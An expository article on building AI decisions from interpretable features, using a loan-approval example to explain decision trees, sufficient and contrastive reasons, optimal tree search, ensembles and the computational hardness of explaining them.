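# Building AI decisions from interpretable features: decision trees, ensembles and their limits for deep networks

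## What it means to trace an AI decision to features

Many AI systems take a description of a case and return a decision about it. A bank's system receives facts about a loan applicant and returns "approve" or "refuse"; a hospital's system receives a scan and returns the probability of a tumour. Each system uses a model, a procedure that turns a list of numbers into an output. Each number is the value of a feature, a measurable property of the case such as income. Engineers usually choose the model's general form and let a training program adjust it until its outputs fit the known answers for a large set of past cases. The resulting model may predict well even though nobody, not even its makers, can explain why it turned down a particular person. Interpretability researchers try to supply that explanation, and one of their older ideas is to build every decision out of parts that a person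 can understand.

A loan applicant has an income of 42 thousand a year, debts equal to 0.45 of that income, one missed payment and three years in the same job. The loan model's input is four numbers: 42, 0.45, 1 and 3. If the model is a decision tree, it tests these numbers against a series of conditions, such as whether the debt ratio is above some limit, until it reaches a decision.

A neural network, the kind of model behind today's chatbots and image recognisers, passes the numbers through layers of small units instead. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight and adds up the results, usually with a constant. In many networks it then replaces a negative total with zero. The number that comes out is the unit's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer. Training sets the weights. Suppose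 that one unit in the first layer has ended up with weights of 0.05 for income, −2 for the debt ratio, −0.5 for missed payments and 0.1 for years in the job, and a constant of zero. For this applicant its activation is

0.05 × 42 − 2 × 0.45 − 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.0

Anyone can check that sum, but it is harder to tell what the 1.0 stands for. It is a feature too, since it measures some property of the applicant, but it has no name, and the next layer mixes it with the activations of all the other units. Large networks have billions of weights. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, their review of research on the insides of networks, that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

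### The proposal and its early statement

Readable parts let people outside the engineering team trace a decision, check it and contest it. Tracing means following "refuse" back to, say, the debt ratio of 0.45. Checking means comparing each step with the applicant's records and with the law. This matters because input errors can be common. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, based on a survey with more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all surveys contain at least one error. Four entries are much easier to get right, and an applicant can check them in a minute.

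*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) sets two conditions for an explanation that would make a decision contestable: it should rest on claims that someone could show to be false, and there should be a natural way to change the decision if they are. "This person missed one payment" meets the first condition. If the bank recorded the payment wrongly, the applicant can ask it to correct the number of missed payments to zero and run the model again, which meets the second. The magazine version of the paper also mentions a more modest use for explanations, which is to help a refused applicant make a stronger application next time.

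An early statement of the proposal in AI safety writing appears in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They imagine a bank that uses a machine learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible, because the algorithm never receives the applicant's race. Yet its approval rate for black applicants keeps falling, and when investigators submit ten equally qualified applicants, the algorithm accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, it may be "nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" it treats them differently. If it is a decision tree, or a Bayesian network (a diagram of which variables depend on which, with probabilities attached),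 an auditor may be able to discover that it uses addresses and marks down people who were born or once lived in poor areas.

This thought experiment proves nothing about real banks, but it shows fairly precisely how readable parts would help an auditor. The auditor finds a question about addresses in the tree, but has to know already that addresses stand in for race. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also list transparency among several things people expect from anyone who holds a social function, along with predictability, auditability and someone to hold responsible.

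Their contrast between model families became something of a common view. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a post from Yudkowsky's own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the passage but questions whether the contrast holds at scale. A system of 200 logical rules may be clearer than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but it is far from obvious how 100,000 rules compare with 100,000 nodes. The post adds that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be no clearer than a large neural network. If that is right, a model's transparency depends mostly on how many parts it has and whether they mean anything to the reader, rather than on its family.

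European law now has a related requirement. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its judgment, the customer must be able to understand which personal data was used in the decision and how. Giving the customer the algorithm is not enough, but it could be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result. A bank that publishes a fully readable model could therefore still owe an applicant a short explanation of their own case.

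Readability also has a drawback, since people who understand a model well enough to contest its decisions can presumably also game it. FICO, the US credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and gives interpretability as a reason. Lipton observes that several of these features are easy to manipulate. For example, a borrower can improve a debt ratio by asking for larger credit lines while spending no more than before.

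### Three senses of "traceable"

People who ask for a traceable decision do not all want the same thing. The loan applicant mostly wants to know which inputs mattered in this one case. A common way to find out is to remove an input and see how far the output moves. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write this as

αᵢ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without i)

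where ℓ is the model's score for the decision and αᵢ is the importance of input i. The formula is simple, but "without" hides a difficulty. An applicant with no value for income does not exist in the bank's records, and an income of zero may describe someone unlike anybody in the training data, so that the model's output there is extrapolation. Madsen and colleagues therefore count such a measurement as meaningful only if training has covered the altered inputs. For the loan it is often safer to ask about a realistic change, such as a debt ratio of 0.35 in place of 0.45. This is also the kind of answer the Court had in mind.

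An auditor wants to know what the model does in general. In the mortgage story, the question is whether addresses stand in for race across all applicants, and explaining a single refusal can't settle that. Sharkey and colleagues describe a similar shift in research. As networks grew, many researchers tried to explain why a model had made one decision. Later researchers, in a field called mechanistic interpretability, study how a model solves a whole class of problems.

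The remaining sense is whether a person could run the model by hand. It can hold when the other two fail, and vice versa. A person can easily run the unit with activation 1.0 but learns almost nothing from it. A competent audit might establish how a huge model treats addresses, even if nobody could work through the model on paper.

### Running a model by hand

Lipton calls this simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the prediction. "Reasonable" is a matter of judgement, though Lipton thinks human limits are tight enough that the disagreement covers only a few orders of magnitude. So no family of models qualifies automatically, and a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A tree with a thousand end points may need only ten questions for any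 single applicant, so the applicant can rerun the case even though an auditor cannot take in the whole tree. Researchers still apply the test. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, compares decision trees whose maximum depth was limited to keep them simulatable.

Lipton distinguishes simulatability from decomposability, which means that each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. Decomposability is closer to the proposal about readable parts. It requires readable inputs, which rules out models with anonymous or heavily engineered features. A readable weight can still mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity, so a reader who takes it for the effect of the vaccine will be wrong.

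The researcher Matthew Barnett raised a different objection to simulatability. Barnett's *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* argues that if a person can step through a model in reasonable time and reach its answers, the model can be no better than a person at the task. That would exclude Monte Carlo tree search, which game programs use to choose moves by exploring many possible continuations, even though people understand the method well. Barnett therefore distinguishes two kinds of simulatability. Decision simulatability is the ability to follow the procedure for an input and arrive at the same output, which for the loan model means taking 42, 0.45, 1 and 3 through the steps. Theory simulatability is the ability to run the algorithm with a pen and blank paper after a few hours of study, without consulting its description. For the loan model, that means deciding the next application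 as the model would, with the file closed. People can do this for Monte Carlo tree search, given enough paper. They can't do it for a large neural network, because nobody can memorise the weights or find in them a rule that would replace them.

Commenters on the post raised several objections. Training might produce a very simple rule that no one had thought of, and such a model would be both better than people and easy to run, so the ceiling Barnett worries about is not strict. A large decision tree also fails the blank-paper test, as a network does, because nobody remembers all the questions. Barnett accepted this. Another commenter pointed out that a person could memorise the training recipe and rebuild the network from the data. Barnett replied that this makes the training transparent but leaves the model as obscure as before, which seems right. The remaining notion is informal, close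 to asking whether a description short enough to remember captures what the model does. It is still useful because it explains why being able to do a model's arithmetic is not enough to understand the model.

Lipton used simulatability to evaluate models, but the term has since also been used to evaluate explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), it refers to how well someone can predict a model's outputs with the help of an explanation. In forward simulation, the person predicts the output from the input and the explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the person studies one case with its output and explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input.

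### Built-in and after-the-fact explanations

An inherently interpretable model's own computation explains its output. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model, such as fitting a small tree to a network's answers. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, offer a practical way to tell the two apart. In an inherently interpretable design, the readable parts are on the path that computes the output, so changing one changes the output directly. The small tree is not on the network's path, so changing one of its questions does not affect the network.

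Post-hoc explanations may misdescribe the model. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computed. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They think the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, such as one that persuades a judge to act on a prediction about reoffending. They also argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot reveal faithfulness, because raters who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation.

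Fidelity is the share of inputs on which a simpler model gives the same answer as the model it imitates. Rudin argues that even high fidelity does not reliably show which features produced a decision. An imitation with 90% fidelity gives a different answer from the original for one person in ten, and an applicant cannot know whether they are that person. Even an imitation that nearly always agrees with the original may use different features. Age and criminal history correlate with race in US arrest data, so a rule that mentions race could reproduce the outputs of a model that never receives race. In Rudin's view, the news organisation ProPublica overlooked this possibility when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the linear model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

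The example also shows that a good test of faithfulness has to change correlated inputs separately. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The race rule would pass on ordinary cases, because race and criminal history vary together. It fails when the tester changes race but keeps age and record fixed, because it predicts a different output and the model's output stays the same. Madsen and colleagues build this idea into their definition of faithfulness. They require the predicted effect of an intervention to be within a stated tolerance of its actual effect, and the intervention to be of a kind that training has covered. Before they call a model inherently interpretable, they also require that the explained parts belong to the computation, that their names describe them correctly,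 and that together they account for a stated share of the output. Even then, the guarantee covers only the specified questions and leaves much of the network unexplained.

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use inherently interpretable models, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make it redundant. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that an approximation always loses something, but they would ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, and use it where it is faithful enough. They also want claims of inherent interpretability to be checked. Many researchers had read attention weights, the numbers that set how much a language network draws on each word, as a built-in explanation, until later experiments cast doubt on it. Rudin's position is hard to fault for a small decision tree, because anyone can verify the explanation by following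 the tree's questions. Jacovi and Goldberg's more cautious approach seems better for a large network with some readable parts.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a faithful explanation of an accurate model describes the model but cannot by itself establish how the world works. A faithful explanation can show the applicant that one missed payment lowered the score. However good the explanation method is, we need evidence about borrowers from outside the model to learn whether missed payments lead to default or merely appear in the same records.

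## How a single decision tree decides and explains

Suppose the bank's loan model is the following decision tree:

1. If the applicant has missed two or more payments, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if debts are at or below 0.40 of income, approve.
3. Otherwise, if income is below 50 thousand, refuse. If it is 50 thousand or more, approve.

The tree has three tests and four end points, called leaves. The applicant from the previous section has missed one payment and so moves on to the second test. The debt ratio of 0.45 is above 0.40, so the third test applies, and an income of 42 thousand leads to refusal. A person can retrace this path through the tree without a computer, and it doesn't use the applicant's years in the job. Leo Breiman, one of the statisticians who developed tree learning, gave trees an "A+" for interpretability. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) quotes the remark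 and adds that there is a trade-off between this interpretability and trees' other qualities.

### How a program grows a tree

A training program builds the tree from past cases with known outcomes. Suppose the bank has records of 100 loans, 60 good and 40 that ended in default. The program first lists the candidate splits, meaning every test that would divide the loans into two groups. For a numerical feature, it needs only one threshold between each pair of neighbouring values. If the records contain incomes of 49 and 51 but none in between, the program can use 50 as the threshold.

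The program then measures how mixed the two groups would be. A common measure is the Gini impurity,

G = 1 − Σ pₖ²

where pₖ is the share of the group that has outcome k. It is zero if all loans in the group ended the same way, and with two outcomes it peaks at 0.5 for an even mix. For the 100 loans together it is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48.

Suppose 20 of the borrowers had missed two or more payments, and 16 of them defaulted. The other 80 include 24 defaults. The impurities of the two groups are

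1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32 and 1 − 0.7² − 0.3² = 0.42

and their average, weighted by group size, is 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.42 = 0.40. The split therefore lowers the impurity by 0.08. A split at an income of 50 might produce two groups of 50 loans with 25 and 15 defaults, which gives an average of 0.46. The program picks the test on missed payments, then repeats the whole procedure inside each group.

The Gini impurity can measure progress that an error count does not. If each leaf predicts its more common outcome, a tree without any tests predicts that everyone repays, and is wrong 40 times. The income split also leaves 40 errors, 25 in one group and 15 in the other. But it lowers the Gini impurity because it separates riskier borrowers from safer ones, which a later test may be able to use.

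This method is greedy, meaning that it chooses the best split available at each step and never reconsiders it. It can miss two features that are useless separately but decisive together, as when borrowers default only if exactly one of two conditions holds. This also makes it hard to know when to stop, because a split that helps little may make possible a later one that helps a lot. Programs usually stop at a maximum depth or when a group becomes too small. Many grow a tree that is too large and then prune it by cutting off branches that contribute little to its predictions.

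Growing a tree greedily is about as fast as sorting the data. However, in *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees*, van der Linden, van den Bos and Demirović (2026) point out that the resulting tree can in theory be larger than necessary by any factor. The loss in accuracy is usually modest. In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) cite an average gap of one to two percentage points between greedy trees and the best possible ones, with gaps of up to ten points on some data sets.

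### Searching for the best small tree

An optimal sparse tree is the tree that minimises

error rate + λ × number of leaves

among all trees up to some maximum depth. The number λ is the price of a leaf. With λ = 0.01 and 100 loans, an extra leaf has to correct more than one loan to be worth having. The tree without tests scores 0.40 + 0.01 = 0.41. Adding the test on missed payments brings the errors down to 4 + 24 = 28, so the score falls to 0.28 + 0.02 = 0.30.

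Finding the minimum is hard because there are so many possible trees. *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (Tu and Fan, 2026) uses a FICO credit data set with 10,459 records and converts its thresholds into 758 yes/no features. A full tree of depth 3 has seven tests, so there are 758⁷, or about 10²⁰, ways to fill them in. At depth 4 there are fifteen tests and about 10⁴³ ways. Better search methods help, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every data set as the data grow.

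Once the first test in a tree is fixed, the two branches are separate problems, so a solver can work on each one alone and store the answer in case the same group of records turns up again. It can also rule out many trees at once. If it has a tree that scores 0.30, where lower is better, and can show that every tree beginning with an income test scores at least 0.31, it can drop all of those trees without building them.

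Tu and Fan ran one such solver, STreeD, on five data sets with between 10,459 and 786,363 records, allowing 600 seconds per run on a desktop computer. They compared it with their own version, which considers at most 20 yes/no features at a time, swaps some of them for others between rounds, and merges records that have become identical. The median times were:

| Maximum depth | STreeD, all features | Tu and Fan's restricted search |
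|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 s | 5 s |
| 3 | 98 s | 13 s |
| 4 | 607 s (time limit) | 18 s |
| 5 | no tree | 42 s |
| 6 | no tree | 95 s |
| 7 | no tree | 224 s |

The restricted search does not guarantee the best tree. That seems to matter little here, since where both methods returned a tree, their accuracy on the training data differed by at most 0.1 percentage points in 60 of 75 comparisons. Babbar and colleagues' program instead searches the top levels of the tree thoroughly and fills in the rest greedily, because a greedy choice near the leaves, where few records and few splits remain, is nearly as good as the best one. It is over 100 times faster than earlier optimal solvers, with a negligible loss in performance.

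Solvers are slowly becoming able to prove that deeper trees are optimal. *An Exact Junction-Tree Extended Formulation for Optimal Classification Trees* (2026) reports a solver that finished the FICO data at depth 5 with λ = 0.01 in 156 or 349 seconds, depending on the version. The competing solvers ran out of time or memory, although one of them, STreeD, had found a tree with the same score without being able to prove it was the best. On a diabetes data set, the new solver also ran out of time. Van der Linden and colleagues compared 18 search orders on data sets with up to 245,057 records, keeping every possible threshold, and almost every search hit their 15-minute limit at the larger depths. According to *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026), interrupting such a solver may leave an unbalanced tree that is worse than a greedy one.

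These limits are less serious than they sound for someone who wants a readable tree. In Tu and Fan's experiments, accuracy on new cases peaked at depth 3 on two data sets, depth 4 on two others and depth 5 on the fifth. Current solvers can handle roughly those depths.

### The path and the reason

The applicant's path contains three conditions: fewer than two missed payments, a debt ratio above 0.40 and an income below 50. Only the last two are reasons for the refusal. The tree refuses anyone with two or more missed payments, so it would have refused this applicant however many payments they had missed.

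A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that fixes the decision, whatever the other features are. The applicant's four values together always form one, so researchers usually want a minimal set, from which nothing can be dropped. Here the only minimal set is the debt ratio of 0.45 and the income of 42. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) traces the term "sufficient reason" to a 2020 paper by Darwiche and Hirth, who made minimality part of the definition. Other researchers call the same thing an abductive explanation.

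The difference matters to the applicant because, with this tree, getting the bank to correct a wrongly recorded missed payment would not change the decision. Having only one missed payment helped the applicant by getting them past the first test, yet it appears on the path to refusal alongside the two facts that caused the refusal.

A program can find a minimal sufficient reason by freeing the features on the path one at a time, which means letting them take any value, and checking whether the tree can then reach a leaf with a different answer. If the number of missed payments is free, every reachable leaf still gives a refusal, so the program drops that feature. If the debt ratio is also free, the tree can reach an approval, so the debt ratio has to stay. Income has to stay for the same reason. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*,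 prove that the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the tree. For one set of trees that took 70 seconds each to train, removing the redundancy took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree. The paper also keeps the path's ranges in the explanation. "Debt ratio above 0.40 and income below 50" covers far more people than "debt ratio 0.45 and income 42", and gives the applicant more information.

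To see directly how to get the loan, the applicant instead needs a contrastive explanation, a minimal set of features whose values could be changed to alter the decision. There are two here: the debt ratio, which the applicant could lower to 0.40, and the income, which the applicant could raise to 50 thousand. Such an explanation is close to what the Court of Justice suggested in the Austrian credit case. A sufficient reason has to include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, because otherwise someone could change the decision without changing any feature in the sufficient reason.

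### How common redundant tests are

A second of the loan tree's four paths also contains a redundant test. The tree approves an applicant with one missed payment, a debt ratio of 0.45 and an income of 60 after all three tests, but the debt ratio makes no difference, since a lower one would also have led to approval.

Reordering the tests cannot remove this redundancy. The tree has two grounds for refusal, too many missed payments or the combination of high debt and low income, and some people meet both. Each person can end up in only one leaf, so the tree needs an extra test to separate the two grounds. Izza and colleagues prove more generally that a tree is free of redundancy only if its minimal reasons never overlap, which is a very restrictive condition. They also show that if a bank refuses anyone with at least one of m warning flags, every tree that gets all cases right, even the smallest,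 has a path with m tests whose outcome depends on a single flag.

Even in toy examples, a tree's paths can include redundant tests. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, trained an optimal tree on a textbook data set about whether to play tennis. One path tests both humidity and the weather outlook, although an overcast outlook determines the answer regardless of humidity.

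The 2022 study used 67 public data sets and two training programs, Interpretable AI and ITI. On average, 32.1% of paths were redundant in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% in the ITI trees. The Interpretable AI tree for a lending data set had 23 paths, of which 73% were redundant, and about a quarter of the features on those redundant paths were unnecessary. The redundant paths covered 80% of all possible combinations of feature values, but not necessarily 80% of real borrowers, who are not spread evenly over those combinations. Sparse optimal trees did no better, with between 55% and 75% of paths redundant in the examples taken from earlier papers. Very deep trees can have many unnecessary tests on a path; one path with 40 tests had sufficient reasons of only five or six features.

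Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means short explanations, we should not call decision trees interpretable. This seems too strong for small trees. The path accurately lists the tests the model ran, and readers go wrong only if they assume that every test was a reason for the decision. A tree's depth also limits the length of its explanations. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel note in *Interpretable DNFs* that every decision in a tree of depth k has a sufficient reason of at most k features. Among commonly used model families, they find this guarantee only in trees of limited depth. For the loan tree, the limit is three features, though two are always enough.

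It makes sense, then, to publish the tree and give each applicant the minimal reason instead of the path. Another option is to rewrite the whole tree as a logical formula, as *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) does. For the loan, the formula is "refuse if there are two or more missed payments, or if the debt ratio is above 0.40 and income is below 50". It makes the same decisions as the tree, and neither ground for refusal includes an unnecessary condition.

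### Why single trees lose accuracy

A leaf gives the same answer for everyone who reaches it. The loan tree treats debt ratios of 0.41 and 0.90 alike but separates 0.40 from 0.41, although the real risk presumably rises gradually. A tree can only approximate a gradual rise with steps. If the risk of default rises in a straight line from 10% to 50% with the debt ratio, a tree needs four leaves to stay within five percentage points of it. If falling income also raises the risk in a straight line, by up to another 40 points, the tree needs at least 64 leaves, because it has to divide the range of one feature again within each step of the other.

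Putting a linear formula instead of a constant in each leaf reduces the number of steps but gives the reader more arithmetic. It also makes the optimal tree harder to find. *CLARITree* (2026) reports that an optimal solver completed only about 60% of its runs on such trees within 600 seconds when it considered 20 thresholds per feature. On some data sets, including Californian house prices, it had not proved an optimum after 64 hours.

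More leaves also mean fewer cases in each. If a bank has 1,000 past loans and a tree with 64 leaves, the average leaf contains about 16 loans. With a true default rate of 30%, the rate observed among 16 loans will typically be off by about 11 points by chance. A deep tree therefore fits chance patterns in its training data. In Tu and Fan's results, average accuracy on the training data kept rising, from 80.1% at depth 4 to 81.0% at depth 7, while accuracy on new cases had already peaked on most of the data sets. One of the peaks at depth 3 was on a credit data set with 150,000 records, so a deep tree is not necessarily worthwhile even with plenty of data.

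The third weakness is instability. When two candidate splits are almost equally good, a few new records can reverse their order. If this changes the first test, the groups below it change too, and often so does every later test. *Boosted decision trees* (2022), a review written for physicists, warns that small changes in the training sample can produce drastically different trees. With enough data, these trees perform about equally well, but their explanations still differ. A bank that retrains its model every year could refuse the same applicant twice and cite different features each time, even if the applicant's finances had not changed.

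Better optimisation does not remove this problem. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020), which studies trees that predict the time until an event such as death, added noise to the training data and found that it degraded optimal and greedy trees in similar ways, though the optimal ones were generally slightly more stable. There may be many good trees for the same data. Babbar and colleagues' program can also approximate the full set of trees whose scores are within a chosen margin of the best, so an analyst can check whether a feature matters in nearly all of them or only in the one the bank picked. When accuracy matters most, the usual remedy is an ensemble, which combines the outputs of many different trees.

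## Ensembles of trees and what combining them costs in traceability

A bank can grow 100 trees instead of one and combine their predictions for each application. Trees grown from the same records by the same method would be identical, so a random forest makes each tree different. For every tree, the program draws a new training set at random from the original records. It may draw the same record several times, and on average it leaves out about 37% of the records. At each split it also considers only a random subset of the d features, usually √d of them for predicting a category and d/3 for predicting a number (Tan, Singh and colleagues, 2022, *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums*). The forest's output is the majority vote of its trees, or their average if they predict numbers.

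Voting helps because the trees make different mistakes. Suppose each of 21 trees gives the right answer for 70% of applicants, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least 11 trees are wrong, which happens for 2.6% of applicants. Real forests gain much less, because their trees learn from overlapping records and share many mistakes. If σ² is the variance of one tree's prediction across training samples, and ρ is the correlation between two trees' predictions, the average of n trees has variance

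ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Adding trees shrinks only the second term. The random subsets of features lower ρ because the trees can't all begin with the same strong feature. Averaging therefore removes much of the instability of single trees.

Gradient boosting builds trees one after another and adds up their outputs. According to *ShapShift* (2026), the first tree predicts the outcome and each later tree compensates for the errors of those before it. Take the 100 loans from the previous section, 40 of which ended in default. A first tree that splits on two or more missed payments predicts a risk of 80% for the 20 borrowers who have them and 30% for the other 80. In the larger group, the remaining error is 0.7 for a borrower who defaulted (1 − 0.3) and −0.3 for one who repaid (0 − 0.3). The second tree predicts these errors. Suppose it splits at a debt ratio of 0.40 and the errors average +0.08 above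 that value and −0.08 below it. The loan applicant's predicted risk is then 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38. Real programs usually add only a fraction of each correction and use hundreds of trees. For yes/no decisions, they add up scores instead of probabilities. In XGBoost, a popular program, the sign of the total determines the class. *Reliable XAI Explanations in Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction for Chagas Cardiomyopathy* (Peixoto Chagas et al., 2026) applies XGBoost to heart patients.

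Adding the outputs of several trees can approximate gradual effects with fewer leaves. In the previous section, a single tree needed 64 leaves to stay within five percentage points of a risk that rose steadily with debt and fell steadily with income. Two trees, one with eight steps for debt and the other with eight steps for income, can match that accuracy with 16 leaves in total.

Combining trees can make predictions much more accurate. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, predicted household income from a US survey of 4,000 respondents. One small tree explained 28% of the variation in income among people outside the training data, and a boosted ensemble of 500 trees explained 55%. But each tree in the ensemble has depth 6 and up to 64 leaves, so the ensemble can contain 32,000 rules, and a single prediction can involve 3,000 tests.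 Breiman graded single trees A+ for interpretability, and random forests A+ for prediction but F for interpretability.

### Folding a vote into one tree

Suppose the bank uses three trees that each test one feature. One votes to refuse if there is a missed payment, one if debts exceed 0.40 of income, and one if income is below 40 thousand. The applicant has one missed payment, a debt ratio of 0.45 and an income of 42 thousand, so the vote is two to one for refusal. This decision is as easy to trace as one from the bank's earlier tree. The missed payment and the debt ratio form the only minimal sufficient reason, and changing either one reverses the decision. Correcting a wrongly recorded missed payment, which made no difference under the earlier tree, would now get the applicant the loan.

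A single tree can make the same decisions as the three small trees. It tests missed payments and then debts. If both results favour the same side, that side has the majority, and otherwise the tree tests income. Two leaves come after two tests and four after three, so the tree has six leaves, as many as those three have together.

With more voters the folded tree becomes much larger. Let n trees, with n odd, each ask one question about a different feature, and let m = (n + 1)/2 be the number of votes that wins. A leaf can give the answer "refuse" only if the path to it contains at least m votes for refusal, because otherwise the untested features could still turn the result. Now consider applicants with exactly m votes for refusal. The path to their leaf must contain all m of these votes, so two applicants with different sets of m votes cannot share a leaf. There are C(n, m) such sets, where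 C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. The tree therefore needs at least C(n, m) leaves for refusal and, by the same argument, C(n, m) for approval. A tree that asks the questions in a fixed order and stops when one side has m votes needs no more than that. The smallest equivalent tree thus has

2 · C(n, (n + 1)/2)

leaves. For three voters this is 2 × 3 = 6. For 21 voters it is 2 × 352,716 = 705,432, although the 21 original trees have only 42 leaves between them.

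The number of explanations grows in the same way. If all 21 trees vote to refuse someone, any 11 of those votes are enough, so the applicant has 352,716 minimal sufficient reasons. The sentence "we refuse anyone who fails at least 11 of these 21 tests" covers them all, so the vote is unreadable only when written as a tree or as a list of reasons.

Computers can also store the vote compactly. In *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, Ji and Darwiche (2026) pass the trees' votes through a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that moves all the votes for refusal to one end. The middle position then gives the majority. The method needs the number of votes to be a power of two, so 21 votes are padded to 32, which takes 191 comparisons to sort. But unlike the one-question trees, the trees in a real forest each test several features and overlap, and no short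 sentence can summarize their vote.

### How hard explanations are to compute

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, measure interpretability by the computing time an explanation needs. They consider five questions about a single decision:

- Is a given set of features a sufficient reason?
- What is the smallest number of features that someone could change to alter the decision?
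- What is the smallest sufficient reason?
- If some features keep their values and the others vary, what share of the combinations gives the same decision?
- What is a feature's Shapley value, a way of dividing credit that comes up again below?

They compare trees with linear models, which add up weighted features and check the total against a threshold:

| Question | One tree | Ensemble of trees | One linear model | Ensemble of linear models |
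|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest change | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Share of combinations | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Shapley value | polynomial | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

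"Polynomial" means that the time grows only as a power of the model's size. NP-complete and coNP-complete problems have no known method that is always fast, as with finding optimal trees, although one well-chosen example can be enough to prove an answer. For instance, an altered application that gets a different answer proves that a set of features is not a sufficient reason. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, since a program has to search through possible reasons and look for counterexamples to each. #P problems require counting all the solutions. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for one tree. The quick method in the previous section finds a reason from which no feature can be dropped, but a different reason may have fewer features.

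Most explanations are harder to compute for an ensemble of decision trees or linear models than for a single tree or linear model. Combining neural networks does not add this difficulty, because a single network can reproduce an ensemble of networks without being much larger than the ensemble.

Bassan and colleagues prove that all five questions stay hard even if no tree exceeds some constant size. Suppose a bank has 50 conditions, and applicants can meet each one in any of three ways, such as having no missed payments, a guarantor or five years in the job. The same fact may count toward one condition and against another. For each condition, a tree with three tests votes to approve if the applicant meets it. Another 49 trees always vote to refuse. Approval takes 50 of the 99 votes, so an applicant has to meet every condition. Finding out whether any combination of changes would get a refused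 applicant approved then means solving 3-SAT, which is NP-complete, even though no tree has more than four leaves. Trees with only one test avoid this difficulty because each feature adds to the total separately, as in the boosted additive models of the next section.

Explanations are easier to compute when an ensemble has fewer trees. An applicant reaches one leaf in each tree, so a program can check every combination of leaves if there are few enough. Three trees with 50 leaves each have 125,000 combinations, while 100 trees with eight leaves each have about 10⁹⁰. With a fixed number of trees, four of the five questions take polynomial time, all but finding the smallest sufficient reason. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise practitioners who care about explanations to prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones, although a person may find the deep trees harder to read.

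Using fewer linear models does not help in the same way. Checking a sufficient reason and finding the smallest change are already hard with two. Suppose one model votes to refuse applicants with T points or fewer, the other votes to refuse those with T points or more, and a tie means approval. Together they refuse only applicants with exactly T points. To check whether an approved applicant could ever be refused, a program has to solve the NP-complete subset-sum problem of whether some combination of features adds up to exactly T. The proof for the smallest sufficient reason uses five linear models. The last two questions are hard even with one. But the subset-sum problem is hard only when the weights are very long numbers. If the bank gives whole points from 0 to 100, a program can quickly tabulate every possible total.

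These are all worst-case results. No method is fast on every ensemble, assuming that P ≠ NP, but a bank's own forest may not be a hard case. With four features and 20 thresholds for each, there are only 21⁴ = 194,481 distinguishable applicants, and a computer can check them all. Larger forests are often manageable too. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (2021) proves that even recognising a minimal sufficient reason is hard for forests in general, then presents a method that works on forests of realistic size. The method translates the trees and their vote into a logical formula and runs a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. Ji and Darwiche's circuits take more computation to build than such formulas, but they let a program list all the sufficient reasons for a decision and all the shortest ways to reverse it.

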